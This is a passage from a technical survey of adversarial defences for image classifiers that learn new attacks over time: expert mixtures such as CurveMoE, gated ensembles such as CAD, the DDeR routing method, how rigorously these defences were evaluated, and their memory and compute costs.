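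The sentinel works surprisingly well without the stored statistics. The paper introduces them because a sentinel exposed to one attack at a time should be unable to coordinate the routers, yet the statistics add only the last three or four points. Perhaps the old captions remain good enough when the defender adds a new one.

### Experts along a path between two networks

Robust CurveMoE, from August 2026, and the two systems after it train on all their attacks together rather than continually. They therefore have no earlier attack to forget, and their results don't cover adding a new one. Their routers still face the same difficulty at test time.

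CurveMoE gets its experts from a curve that connects two trained networks. Let θ₁ be the weights of a network trained against ℓ1 attacks and θ₂ those of one trained against ℓ∞ attacks. For each t between 0 and 1, the curve gives another complete network:

φ(t) = (1 − t)² θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) ω + t² θ₂

At t = 0.5, for example, the weights are a quarter θ₁, half ω and a quarter θ₂. The endpoints stay fixed, and training adjusts ω, which controls how the curve bends. The method works as follows:

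1. For each batch, the defender picks a random t and trains the network at that point against the worst of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on each image.
2. The defender tests networks along the finished curve. Those near one end resist ℓ1 attacks best, those near the other end resist ℓ∞ attacks best, and resistance to ℓ2 attacks peaks in between.
3. Networks whose lowest score over the three norms is more than two points below the best such score are ruled out. Of the rest, the method picks the best one on clean images and the best one under each norm.
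4. These four networks supply four experts in each of the three layers that respond most strongly to attacks. One network from the curve supplies all the other layers.
5. A router in each of the three layers picks a single expert. The defender trains the routers and experts together on clean and attacked images.

Since the three routers choose independently, an image can take any of 4³ = 64 paths. It might pass through the ℓ1 expert in one layer and the ℓ∞ expert in the next, so the phrase "the expert for this attack" is imprecise.

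*Robust CurveMoE* compares the system with two methods that each produce a single network meant to resist attacks in all three norms. MSD trains one network on the worst of the three attacks, and ERMC takes one network from a curve. All scores under attack come from AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Method | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | MSD | 54.72% | 24.85% | 33.16% | 17.63% |
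| CIFAR-100 | ERMC | 55.65% | 17.42% | 35.90% | 18.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | CurveMoE | 58.34% | 28.40% | 36.48% | 19.71% |
| ImageNet-100 | MSD | 69.90% | 62.10% | 49.80% | 38.20% |
| ImageNet-100 | ERMC | 67.22% | 42.18% | 50.68% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100 | CurveMoE | 73.58% | 67.62% | 54.34% | 41.96% |

CurveMoE is better on every measure, including union accuracy. It gains most on clean images and under ℓ1 attacks. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the hardest of the three, it gains only about 1.5 points, which limits the union score.

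Using separate experts has not eliminated the loss in robust accuracy that comes with defending against attacks in several norms. Chen and colleagues trained the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-100 against ℓ∞ attacks alone. Their model reached 57.60% clean accuracy and 23.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. CurveMoE had about the same clean accuracy but scored nearly four points lower under AutoAttack. The training recipes differ, so the gap is only approximate.

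The rule in step 3 is meant to limit how far the experts specialise. Loosening the limit to ten points raises clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 62.73% and ℓ∞ accuracy to 22.29%, but it also admits experts that are very weak outside their own norm, and an attacker can steer images to those experts.

### Nine networks with a soft gate

Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, use complete networks as experts and never choose just one. Their system has nine ResNet-18 networks. One trains on clean images, four on FGSM images and four on PGD images. The strength of the FGSM attacks varies at random between 0.01 and 0.09 during training, and the number of PGD steps between 10 and 50. The gate is a small network that looks at the raw image and outputs nine weights that add up to 1:

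output = w₁(x) f₁(x) + … + w₉(x) f₉(x)

After the experts have trained separately, the gate and all nine networks train together on batches with equal parts clean, FGSM and PGD images. The experts can therefore drift from their original specialities.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10, with PGD at 8/255 and 50 steps. Except for the last row, the comparison networks also come from Meymani and Razavi-Far, who retrained AdvMoE themselves.

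| System | Clean | FGSM at 0.03 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undefended ResNet-18 | 92.35% | 40.97% | 36.95% |
| One ResNet-18 trained on PGD | 87.99% | 41.46% | 58.26% |
| AdvMoE, retrained | 88.27% | 40.88% | 44.01% |
| Divided We Fall | 91.19% | 74.76% | 64.37% |
| AdvMoE, original paper | 80.15% | – | 51.83% |

On SVHN the system scored 92.35% on clean images and 63.88% under PGD, which would be a very good result for ResNet-18 networks if the attack were strong. The attack looks weak, though, so the PGD score is less reliable than the clean accuracy. Undefended networks kept between 37% and 50% accuracy under this attack, whereas an undefended mixture in the experiments of Chen and colleagues fell to 0% under PGD with the same size and number of steps. Fifty steps of PGD also did little more damage to the undefended ResNet-18 than a single FGSM step.

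It is also unclear what produced the improvement, because Meymani and Razavi-Far did not test the system with fewer experts, equal weights or fixed attack strengths. The gain might come from the gate, from having nine networks or from the varied training attacks. All the attacks use the ℓ∞ norm, so the experts trained on attacks found by different search procedures but are meant to resist the same kind of change.

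### Expert layers inside a convolutional network

*Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025) assigns no speciality to its experts. It takes ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-100 and replaces a block of layers with several parallel copies, which serve as the experts, and a gate that activates the k highest-scoring ones. Training uses seven-step PGD, and the tests use 20-step PGD and AutoPGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack.

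Expert blocks added little or no robustness to networks trained on clean images. With adversarial training, they improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy. One block near the end of the network worked best, and a second did not reliably help. Activating two experts worked better than activating one, but activating more than two added little. Robustness rose with the total number of experts up to about eight and then fell, perhaps because each expert received too few training images.

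An expert that happens to receive more images early in training improves faster, so the gate sends it still more, and the other experts hardly learn. Researchers counter this problem, called routing collapse, with an additional loss that rewards even use. One version maximises the entropy of the experts' average shares, −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ, which is 1.39 when four experts share the images equally and 0 when one gets them all. This version kept several experts active, but another common one, the switch loss, did not prevent collapse.

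Some experts from the collapsed networks were unexpectedly more robust alone than the complete network with its gate. When Pavlitska and colleagues turned off the gate and sent every image through one of these experts, accuracy under PGD was about 25%, up to 7.5 points higher than an ordinary ResNet-18. These few experts had received most of the adversarial training, but the gate did not always use them. On clean images, the gate generally did better than any fixed expert.

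### Picking one expert or weighting them all

CurveMoE uses hard routing, in which only the top expert in each layer processes the image. Its designers argue that averaging would let experts that are weak under an attack outweigh the one that resists it. Hard routing also saves computation, but a small change to the image can route it to a different expert, and the right expert then has no influence.

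Meymani and Razavi-Far prefer soft routing because the weights change gradually and every expert keeps learning, which makes collapse less likely. But their gate combines raw scores, as CAD's does, so even an expert with a small weight can change the prediction.

Pavlitska and colleagues found that two active experts beat one, which favours a compromise between hard and soft routing. DDeR also combines the two, since its sentinel selects a single router, which then blends several experts. No study directly compares hard and soft routing with the same experts. *Divided We Fall* compares its soft gate with AdvMoE's hard routers, but the two systems also differ in the number of experts and the training method.

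Whether routers must be forced to use experts evenly probably depends on whether the experts already differ when routing begins. CurveMoE's experts do, and an additional balancing loss made no consistent difference to it. Pavlitska and colleagues' experts come to differ only through the gate's choices, so an early imbalance matters much more.

### When sharing brings forgetting back

A router can forget old experts even when those experts are frozen. *Scene-Adaptive Continual Learning for CSI-based Human Activity Recognition with Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes this problem in a system that recognises people's activities from wireless signals. If the router trains only on the newest data, the newest expert is always the correct choice, so the router starts sending old inputs there too. The remedy is to replay a small, balanced sample of old data while training the router. DDeR's stored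 statistics serve the same purpose without keeping images.

Another solution is a router trained without gradients. *Latent-LoRA* (2026), a method for language models, fits a separate Gaussian mixture to each task's inputs, using features from a frozen layer. The router assigns each new input to the task whose mixture makes it most probable. On one series of tasks, Latent-LoRA scored 0.01 on a measure of forgetting, compared with 17.23 for O-LoRA, an earlier adapter method.

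This may work less well for attacks. Language tasks often differ visibly in wording, whereas FGSM and PGD images can be nearly the same. Adding a mixture for a new attack could therefore cause the router to send the new expert images that used to go to an older one, even though the older mixture has not changed. This mistake does little harm if both experts resist both attacks, but a great deal if one was trained for StAdv and the other for ℓ∞.

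The same distinction applies to sharing experts. Related attacks can benefit from common weights. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, training on ℓ∞ attacks restored the ℓ2 accuracy that StAdv training had destroyed. Sharing also gives the defender trained weights to start from when there are few images of a new attack. Sharing does harm when two attacks need different weights and training continues on only one of them. *Mixtures of SubExperts for Large Language Continual Learning* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for language models, where separate adapters take up more and more storage and reused ones can interfere with each other.

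When all the attacks are present throughout training, sharing parameters causes competition but not forgetting, and a moderate amount of sharing seems best. Giving CurveMoE separate experts in five layers instead of three raised union accuracy from 18.23% to 19.45% on CIFAR-100 and from 39.65% to 42.93% on ImageNet-100. With seven layers, union accuracy fell slightly on both datasets.

When a model learns attacks in sequence, changes to shared experts can also disrupt a router's choices, even if the router has not changed. Chen and colleagues first trained the routers of a mixture to resist attacks, then froze them and trained the rest of the network. The whole system became more robust, but attacks changed the routers' choices more often than before. DDeR's old routers similarly combine experts that later stages keep modifying. Its ablation has no version with separate experts for each attack,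 so it is unknown how much forgetting comes from sharing them.

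## What happens when the attacker can see the whole ensemble

The appeal of gated defences such as CAD and adaptive smoothing is that they seem to escape the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The argument for them has three premises:

1. An ordinary model is right on nearly all clean images.
2. A model trained on attacked images is right on most attacked images.
3. A gate can tell clean images from attacked ones.

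If all three are true, the gate can send each image to the model that handles it well, and the system is accurate on both clean and attacked images. The same argument works for routers, with attack A and attack B in place of clean and attacked.

The reasoning is valid, but its premises may hold for only some attacked images. A gray-box attacker produces images that fool the ordinary model, and a gate may detect almost all of them. An attacker who knows the whole system can search for images that fool the ordinary model and that the gate classifies as clean. The argument holds against this attacker only if the gate detects those images too.

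### What the gate has to withstand

Suppose the gate sends each image to a single model. For a given picture, let T be the permitted changes that fool the ordinary model, D those that fool the defence model, and G those that the gate takes for clean. The system fails if any permitted change lies in

(T and G) or (D and not G)

A gray-box test picks one change from T without regard to G or D, so it shows only how the system handles that change. If the gate recognises 99% of such images, and each picture had 100 different changes that fool the ordinary model, each with an independent 1% chance of passing for clean, at least one would pass for 63% of pictures. Real chances are not independent, but an attacker who can follow the gate's gradient can search for a change that passes instead of trying them at random.

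Gates are vulnerable. In Bai and colleagues' tests of adaptive smoothing, accuracy under PGD dropped sharply once the attacker could see the mixing network, and recovered only when that network was trained on stronger attacks. CAD's gate was trained only on random noise, not on attacks.

Attacking the parts of a system separately can also make it look much more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues, who blended two mixtures of experts, adversarially trained a mixture of four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 79.08%, which fell to 78.91% when PGD attacked the router's choices, 73.85% when it attacked the experts, and 53.74% when it attacked the complete system. In the router attack the experts still see the clean image, and in the expert attack the router does, so neither tests a change that affects both. PGD is a weak attack on these mixtures, so the true accuracy under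 attack is probably lower.

They also noticed that accuracy sometimes dropped suddenly during training. They attribute these drops to the router switching attacked images to a different expert that had learned little about resisting attacks.

### CAD under a white-box attack

In the March 2025 version of *Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023), Wang, Ling and colleagues also tested CAD on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who can see both the target model and the defence model. The table shows the results alongside CAD's gray-box scores.

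| System | Attacker | Accuracy under the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | Gray-box | 93.4–95.4% |
| CAD | White-box | 51.7–55.2% |
| Plain adversarial training | White-box | 34–36% |
| CAD built on a robust network | White-box | 73–80% |
| The same robust network alone | White-box | 71.6–78.8% |

CAD loses about 40 points of accuracy when the attacker can see its two main networks. It still beats its plain adversarial training baseline by at least 15 points, but that baseline is surprisingly weak. RobustBench lists a plain adversarially trained network at 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, and Zhou and Hua measured 45.52% under PGD for their own. CAD's lead over either of these networks would be roughly six to eleven points.

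CAD scores much higher when it starts from a robust network, but it adds only one or two points to that network's robustness. The network was trained with images from a diffusion model, and RobustBench lists this training method at 67.31% under AutoAttack with the same architecture. The attacks in CAD's test were therefore probably weaker than AutoAttack, and CAD's 73–80% is probably too high as well.

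The robust network's scores also help settle a doubt about CAD's main comparison. In that comparison, the robust network's training method scored 71.7–76.0% in what CAD's designers call a black-box test, almost the same as its 71.6–78.8% in the white-box test. It seems the adversarially trained baselines faced something close to a direct attack while CAD did not.

The white-box experiment reports neither AutoAttack results nor clean accuracy. Clean accuracy matters because CAD's defence model alone is only 55.9% accurate on clean images, so a version of CAD that relied heavily on that model could do well under attack and badly on clean images. The description of what the attacker can see also does not mention the gate. If the attack left the gate out, the experiment did not test the premise that most needs testing, and 51.7–55.2% is only an upper limit on CAD's robust accuracy.

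A direct attack reduces the target model's accuracy to about zero, and in the gray-box experiments the defence model never trained against attacks on itself. If the white-box experiment used the same training, two such networks should not classify half of the attacked images correctly. The attack may have failed to account for the gate, which would explain the result, although other weaknesses in the attack could too.

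### The comparison with AIR

The same paper compares CAD with AIR, the replay method that stores no images, using the scores that Zhou and Hua published. After training on clean images, FGSM and PGD in turn, AIR scored 75.75% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 53.51% under FGSM and 43.12% under PGD. In the reverse order, the scores were 76.66%, 52.44% and 42.35%. Wang and colleagues consider both the clean and the robust accuracy too low for practical use.

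CAD's white-box scores are at least eight points above AIR's PGD score and about level with its FGSM score. However, some conditions favoured AIR and others favoured CAD. AIR used a larger network (WideResNet-34-10 rather than WideResNet-28-10), had the full training set for every attack and knew the attack's identity at test time. CAD had a second network to handle clean images. Zhou and Hua attacked a single network directly, so there was no gate for their attacks to miss.

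Neither method has AutoAttack results in this comparison. Zhou and Hua left AutoAttack out because people normally use it to evaluate defences, not to train them. That explains why it was not a stage in their sequence, but they could still have run it on the finished network.

### Steering an image to the wrong expert

When a router picks one expert, an attacker can also try to influence that choice. CurveMoE has an expert that is best against ℓ1 attacks but weaker against ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ∞ attacker who could get the router to choose that expert would have an easier model to fool.

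*Robust CurveMoE* tests this with an ℓ∞ attack that pushes the router towards the ℓ1 expert while pushing that expert towards a wrong answer. The paper runs the attack with three limits on how far an expert's weakest score may trail the best: two points (the default), five and ten.

| Dataset | Limit | Clean | ℓ∞, AutoAttack | ℓ∞, aimed at the ℓ1 expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 points | 58.34% | 19.71% | 14.58% |
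| CIFAR-100 | 5 points | 61.28% | 21.45% | 9.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 points | 62.73% | 22.29% | 9.74% |
| ImageNet-100 | 2 points | 73.58% | 41.96% | 38.18% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5 points | 73.86% | 42.85% | 31.79% |
| ImageNet-100 | 10 points | 73.84% | 47.53% | 15.67% |

A defender who looked only at clean accuracy and AutoAttack would choose the loosest limit. On ImageNet-100, that choice gains more than five points under AutoAttack but loses more than 22 points against the attack on the ℓ1 expert. Specialising the experts increases both the benefit of a good routing choice and the harm from a bad one.

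Even the strictest limit leaves a problem that the paper does not discuss. On CIFAR-100, the two single-network methods that CurveMoE beats, MSD and ERMC, scored 17.63% and 18.32% under ℓ∞ attacks, and they have no router to attack. If 14.58% is the complete system's accuracy, as the description suggests, CurveMoE is less robust to ℓ∞ attacks than either, and its published union accuracy of 18.23% is too high. On ImageNet-100, CurveMoE's 38.18% is level with MSD and about two points below ERMC.

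The attack also concentrated on one of the four experts in each layer. An attacker who could choose among all four for each image might do better.

### Defences that adjust to each image

The same pattern appears in defences that do extra optimisation on every image they receive, either to clean the image or to adjust the classifier. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine of these defences with attacks suited to each, and found all nine less robust than their papers had reported. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five of them, with the accuracy of the underlying network for comparison.

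| Defence | Original paper | Re-test | Network without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purification with a score-based model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Purification with a self-supervised task | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Purification guided by a detector (AID-Purifier) | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Purification by contrastive learning | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

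Four of the nine defences made an already robust network weaker. AID-Purifier is especially relevant to gated ensembles because it relies on a network trained to tell attacked images from clean ones. When Croce and colleagues prepared images against the underlying classifier, AID-Purifier seemed to raise robust accuracy from 49.3% to 56.0%. When they attacked the complete system, it lowered accuracy to 43.8%. On SVHN, it raised accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1% under direct attack, but the classifier there was unusually weak, and accuracy had been 62.0% on images prepared against the classifier alone.

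The score-based purifier in the first row is also a baseline in CAD's main comparison, where it scored 79.1–85.4% on CIFAR-10, more than twice its accuracy under a direct attack. CAD's own gray-box scores come from the same comparison.

Gated ensembles don't optimise anything at test time, so an attacker can compute their gradients more easily than those of most of these defences. But as in these defences, the computation depends on the image, and an attack that ignores this can miss the most damaging changes. The re-tests of averaging ensembles and of Ensemble Everything Everywhere had similar results for other reasons.

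### How DDeR was tested

*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* states that each attack method generated its own training and test images, but does not state which model those images were meant to fool. The results suggest that the target was not the finished system.

After the five-attack sequence, DDeR was more accurate under AutoAttack (68.49%) than under 20-step PGD (67.38%), apparently with the same perturbation limit of 8/255. AutoAttack includes stronger versions of PGD, so it should leave lower accuracy. Four of the six other methods in the comparison also scored higher under AutoAttack, so the cause is probably the test images rather than something specific to DDeR.

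Croce and colleagues found the same reversal in contrastive purification, which had scored 67.79% under AutoAttack and 64.64% under PGD. The original evaluation used adversarial images generated against the underlying network. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails or when the network already misclassifies that image, so most of the transferred images were unaltered. AutoAttack also stops once it succeeds, without trying to make the wrong answer more confident, so its images are less likely to fool a different model.

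The CW and DeepFool attacks provide stronger evidence. Both normally search for the smallest change that fools a model, and the DDeR paper gives no size limit for either. If they were run against the finished system without a limit, they should fool it on almost every image. But DDeR was 68.53% accurate under CW and 69.79% under DeepFool, compared with 70.34% on clean images.

All this is an inference from the published numbers, and in one of the paper's experiments accuracy does fall as the attack gets stronger, as it should. After a sequence of four PGD attacks, DDeR's accuracy was 55.78% with 20 steps at 8/255, 51.03% with 50 steps, and 24.12% with 50 steps at 16/255. But DDeR beats plain adversarial training by only 1.4 to 3.5 points in this experiment, whereas its lead under PGD in the five-attack comparison is about 30 points.

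### When the attacker doesn't know the defence

Papers proposing these systems reply that white-box attackers are rare. The DDeR paper calls white-box attacks highly effective but of limited practicality, and the CAD paper assumes a gray-box attacker.

This is reasonable when the attacked images already exist and their makers will not respond to the defence. Suppose a company filters uploaded pictures with a widely available classifier, and people share altered images that get past it. A second model trained on those images could catch many of them, even if it would fail against an attacker who studied it. Gray-box accuracy fairly measures that benefit, but it does not measure robustness against new attacks.

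Keeping a defence secret protects it much less when attackers can submit images and see the answers. Croce and colleagues attacked the anti-adversary layer using only the class returned for each query, with no knowledge of the defence or the network behind it. With 10,000 queries per image, accuracy fell to 66.6%, the same as without the layer. Its designers had reported 79.2%. Limiting the number of queries makes such an attack harder.

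The gray-box setup also conflicts with the reason for continual defence. Wang and colleagues motivate CAD by observing that new attacks "exploit the vulnerabilities of existing defenses and bypass them", but the new attacks in their gray-box experiments all target the original classifier. A sequence of attackers who each studied the latest version of CAD would be a much harder test, and closer to the problem they describe.

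### What a convincing test would include

For a gated or routed defence that learns one attack after another, the evidence so far suggests these requirements:

- The evaluator reports clean and robust accuracy for the same finished system with the same settings.
- After every stage, the evaluator runs all earlier attacks again on the current system. Stored images show only that the system still recognises old pictures.
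- Some attacks work through the gate and the models together, and some try to steer images to each of the weaker experts. An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all of them.
- The evaluator also tries images prepared against each component, including those that failed to fool it, and an attack that uses only the system's answers.
- The strongest component faces the same tests alone, to show what the rest of the system adds.
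- Accuracy falls as the size limit grows, and reaches about zero when there is no limit.

AutoAttack alone is not enough for such systems. On an undefended mixture of experts for CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that AutoAttack left 14.25% accuracy when it targeted the whole system and 2.95% when it targeted only the experts. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes, targeting the whole system was more effective, leaving 14.24% accuracy compared with 26.11% for targeting only the experts. Neither version was consistently stronger, so the evaluator has to run both. RobustBench likewise treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. One defence it lists, which adjusts to each image, has 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 64.20% under a better attack, below the 66.56% of the network it was built on.

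MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing come closest to meeting these requirements. Their designers attacked the complete systems with methods adapted to them. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of both systems is within a percentage point of CAD's. The evidence for their robustness is much stronger, but it covers only one type of attack, and the systems do not learn to resist new types. As of April 2026, CAD had no entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

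## Memory and compute

A defence that learns one attack after another needs memory to store its parameters (weights) and the data it keeps from earlier attacks, and compute to train on each update and process each image at test time. Reducing one of these four requirements often leaves the others unchanged. For example, CAD keeps hardly any data but runs two full networks on every image.

### How the costs grow with the number of attacks

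Suppose the defender has faced n attacks. Let M be the size of one network in bytes, N the number of classes, and d the number of features that the network passes to its final layer. Each stored number takes up four bytes.

A defender who trains a separate network for every attack and also keeps the original classifier, as in premium CAD, stores

(n + 1) · M + n · I

where I is the size of the images that the defender keeps from each attack. With a soft gate, which mixes the outputs of all the networks, each image has to pass through all n + 1 of them. A hard router needs only one pass, but the unused networks still take up storage.

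Ordinary CAD has a single defence model for all attacks, so it stores

2 · M + n · (2 · N · d · 4)

Each new attack adds one prototype and one output per class, each with d numbers. Each image still goes through two networks and a small gate, however many attacks there are.

A system with shared experts and a router for each attack, such as DDeR, stores

B + m · E + n · R

Here B is the size of the frozen backbone, m is the number of experts, and E is the size of one expert. R covers everything specific to one attack, which in DDeR means a router, a caption and some feature statistics. Each image passes through the backbone and the few experts the router selects.

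### What the two versions of CAD store

Wang and colleagues measured both versions of CAD on CIFAR-10 after two, three and four attacks. The last row of the table is an extrapolation.

| Attacks so far | CAD, prototypes | CAD, model | Premium, images | Premium, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3 KB | 141 MB | 257 MB | 280 MB |
| 3 | 75.5 KB | 141 MB | 377 MB | 419 MB |
| 4 | 100.4 KB | 141 MB | 504 MB | 558 MB |
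| 9 (calculated) | 226 KB | 141 MB | 1,134 MB | 1,253 MB |

The prototypes are the size the formula predicts. Ten classes with 640 four-byte features each take 25,600 bytes, or 25 KB, per attack. The new outputs add another 25 KB, which is too little to show in a total of 141 MB.

The model sizes evidently leave out the target model. A WideResNet-28-10 has about 36.5 million weights, which take up 139 MB. CAD's 141 MB is therefore one network plus about 2 MB, probably for the gate, and premium CAD's 280 MB is two networks plus the same 2 MB. The target model has the same architecture and must also run, so both versions need another 139 MB. After nine attacks, the networks would take up about 280 MB in CAD and 1.4 GB in premium CAD.

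Premium CAD's image store could be much smaller. It keeps 10,000 images per attack, which take up 117 MB if each colour value uses four bytes. This is close to the growth shown in the table. Using one byte per value, as ordinary image files do, would reduce this to 29 MB. However, premium CAD also retrains its gate on the 50,000 clean training images, and the reported sizes are too small to include them.

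For images as small as CIFAR-10's, storing prototypes instead of the images saves little memory overall. Ordinary CAD receives 100 images of each attack, and keeping them all at one byte per value would take 300 KB per attack, or less than 3 MB after nine attacks. That is twelve times what the prototypes need, but only about 1% of the size of the two networks.

The saving is more useful on ImageNet-100. A prototype set there has 100 classes with 2,048 features each, or about 0.8 MB per attack. The 1,000 images that CAD receives of each attack would take up about 144 MB uncompressed, more than the defence model itself. After nine attacks, the calculation gives 7 MB for prototypes and 1.3 GB for images. (A defender can't shrink the images much with JPEG compression, because it would alter the very noise that the defence has to learn.)

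CAD also limits growth by testing the new images before each update and discarding those it already classifies correctly. If a new attack closely resembles a known one, few images are left to learn from, and updates concentrate on attacks that still succeed.

### What DDeR's parameter count leaves out

*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* compares the resources that different methods need for training on ImageNet-1K. All the methods use ViT-B/16, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches.

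| Method | Learnable parameters | Peak training memory | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82 million | 22.5 GB | 38.6 GFLOPs |
| AFD | 89 million | 27.8 GB | 42.6 GFLOPs |
| SSEAT | 83 million | 32.5 GB | 40.4 GFLOPs |
| DDeR | 58,000 | 19.4 GB | 23.8 GFLOPs |

A GFLOP is a billion arithmetic operations. DDeR has the lowest figure in every column, but its advantage is far larger in learnable parameters than in memory or computation. It trains fewer than a thousandth as many weights as SSEAT but uses 60% as much memory.

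Most of DDeR's weights are in the frozen CLIP backbone, which is not included in the count of learnable parameters. CLIP's image encoder has about 86 million weights (about 330 MB at four bytes each), and the defender has to store it and run it on every image. The text encoder has roughly 63 million more, but the system may not need it after training, because once the captions stop changing, the defender can compute each caption's features once and store those instead.

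Most of DDeR's 13 GB memory saving over SSEAT probably comes from the intermediate results that the processor holds during training, and from SSEAT's second copy of the network, which serves as a teacher. DDeR's small number of learnable parameters explains little of the saving. Adam, the training algorithm that DDeR uses, keeps a gradient and two running averages for every weight it trains, which would take up about 1 GB for SSEAT's 83 million weights. SSEAT also stores images, but a thousand of them at this resolution need only about 144 MB.

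The DDeR paper lists a single RTX 3090 graphics card, which has 24 GB of memory, but five of the six competing methods used more than that at their peak. Those methods must have run on another machine or with some of their data stored outside the card.

The last column can't be the work per image at test time, because its figures for PGD training and AFD differ. Both train the same architecture, so the resulting networks do the same amount of work per image. DDeR adds experts, routers and a sentinel to that architecture, so it should be slightly slower than a plain ViT-B/16. If the sentinel needs features that the experts have not altered, each image may have to pass through the backbone twice, once to choose the router and once to classify.

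DDeR's storage grows slowly with the number of attacks. A caption has 16 vectors of 512 numbers, which take up 32 KB. The feature statistics take up about 1 MB per attack with the full covariance matrix, or 4 KB with a single variance for each feature. Unlike these, CAD's prototypes and outputs grow with the number of classes, and with 2,048 features they would need about 16 MB per attack on the full ImageNet.

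The comparison leaves out the compute needed to make the attacked images, which may be the largest part of the total. The CW attack in DDeR's sequence takes 1,000 steps per image. Running it on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images would take 1.28 billion passes through a network, more than 30 times as many as DDeR's 30 epochs of training on the results. Square can use up to 10,000 queries per image.

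### Training time for a sequence of attacks

The best measurements of training time come from the four-attack CIFAR-10 sequence of Dai and colleagues. The table compares retraining on all four attacks at once with sequential updating, where the defender starts with ℓ2 attacks and then adds StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor. There are two sequential versions, one with a penalty on logit changes and one without, and both use one known attack per batch. The total for the version without the penalty is the sum of its four stages.

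| Training | Hours | Clean | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, worst attack per image | 61.1 | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% |
| Retraining, every attack on every image | 51.6 | 87.77% | 54.50% | 30.39% |
| Retraining, one random attack per batch | 13.2 | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% |
| Sequential, with the penalty | 26.9 | 87.62% | 58.85% | 34.92% |
| Sequential, without the penalty | 15.7 | 86.64% | 54.41% | 29.44% |

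Sequential updating with the penalty takes less than half as long as the best retraining method, but its union accuracy is 2.5 points lower. Without the penalty, it is slightly slower and slightly less robust than retraining with one random attack per batch.

These totals are only part of the comparison, because a defender must retrain whenever a new attack appears. Of the 26.9 hours, the initial training takes 17.2, and the three updates take 3.5, 2.9 and 3.4. A defender who instead started with 8.7 hours of ℓ2 training and retrained with random attacks at each of the three later stages would need about 48 hours in total, if each retraining took 13.2 hours. That defender would also wait four times as long for protection against the newest attack.

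The comparison somewhat favours retraining. The retraining times include only the epochs up to the one with the best results, but a defender who doesn't know in advance which epoch that will be has to train for longer. The update times include all ten epochs.

The penalty roughly doubles the initial training time, from 8.7 to 17.2 hours, but adds only 0.6 to 1.1 hours to each update. The defender can do the initial training before any new attack appears, when no grace period applies.

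Update time grows with the number of known attacks if the defender tries all of them on each image. Updates took 4.0, 5.6 and 8.5 hours with two, three and four attacks, or about two hours per attack. At that rate, an update with nine known attacks would take about 19 hours, and the total time over a long sequence of attacks would grow with the square of its length. Choosing one attack per batch keeps the time per update nearly constant, but each attack gets a smaller share of the training as more attacks are added. With nine attacks and ten epochs, each attack gets about one epoch on average, which may not be enough to prevent forgetting.

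CAD's updates need far less computation than its first stage because they change only the final layer. Training for four epochs on 100 images takes 400 passes through the network, compared with five million in the first stage. The first stage itself needs less computation than ordinary adversarial training. CAD runs PGD once per image, against a fixed target model, while ordinary adversarial training repeats the attack in every epoch against the model's latest weights. With ten attack steps and 100 epochs, this reduces the total number of passes, including those for the attack, from 55 million to 5.5 million.

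Much of this saving depends on the gray-box assumption. If attackers targeted the defence model, the defender would have to generate new attacks as the model changed, and probably retrain its feature extractor too.

### Three ways to shrink an ensemble

Sharing a backbone saves storage and computation, and the two versions of CAD give a rough idea of how much it lowers accuracy. After nine attacks, ordinary CAD, which shares a backbone, needs a fifth as much storage for its networks as premium CAD and runs two networks per image instead of ten. With nine ℓ∞ attacks, it was almost as accurate as premium CAD. With attacks under four different norms, its final accuracy was 17 points lower, though premium CAD also had far more images of each new attack.

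Sparse activation reduces computation but not storage. A router selects a few experts for each image, but the others must stay in memory because the next image may be routed to them. AdvMoE, for example, was more robust than a plain network the size of one path through it and used about the same computation per image, but it had to store more weights.

Whether a gate can save computation depends on its input. CAD's gate uses only the image, so it could run first and skip the defence model when the image is almost certainly clean. On a website where nearly all uploads are clean, that would cut the average computation from two networks per image to little more than one. Skipping the defence model would also make the gate's mistakes harder to correct, because a network that doesn't run can't contribute to the answer. The mixing network in adaptive smoothing uses internal features from both classifiers,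 so both have to at least partly process every image.

Distillation trains a single network, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's outputs. The defender then stores and runs one 139 MB network instead of ten. The effect on robustness is much less certain, because the student has a single set of weights and may run into the same conflict between attacks as other single networks. A new attack would also require another round of distillation with examples of the old attacks, so the defender would still have to store those examples or a substitute.

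### Generating models instead of storing them

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. It produces a different model from each new set of random numbers, so a small amount of storage can supply an ensemble of any size. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to protect the cameras of self-driving cars. Its system detects objects rather than classifying whole images, and the attacks are printed patches or other visible patterns that hide an object, such as a stop sign, from the car. The system trains only on clean images and does not learn new attacks, but its measurements show how much this kind of compression can save.

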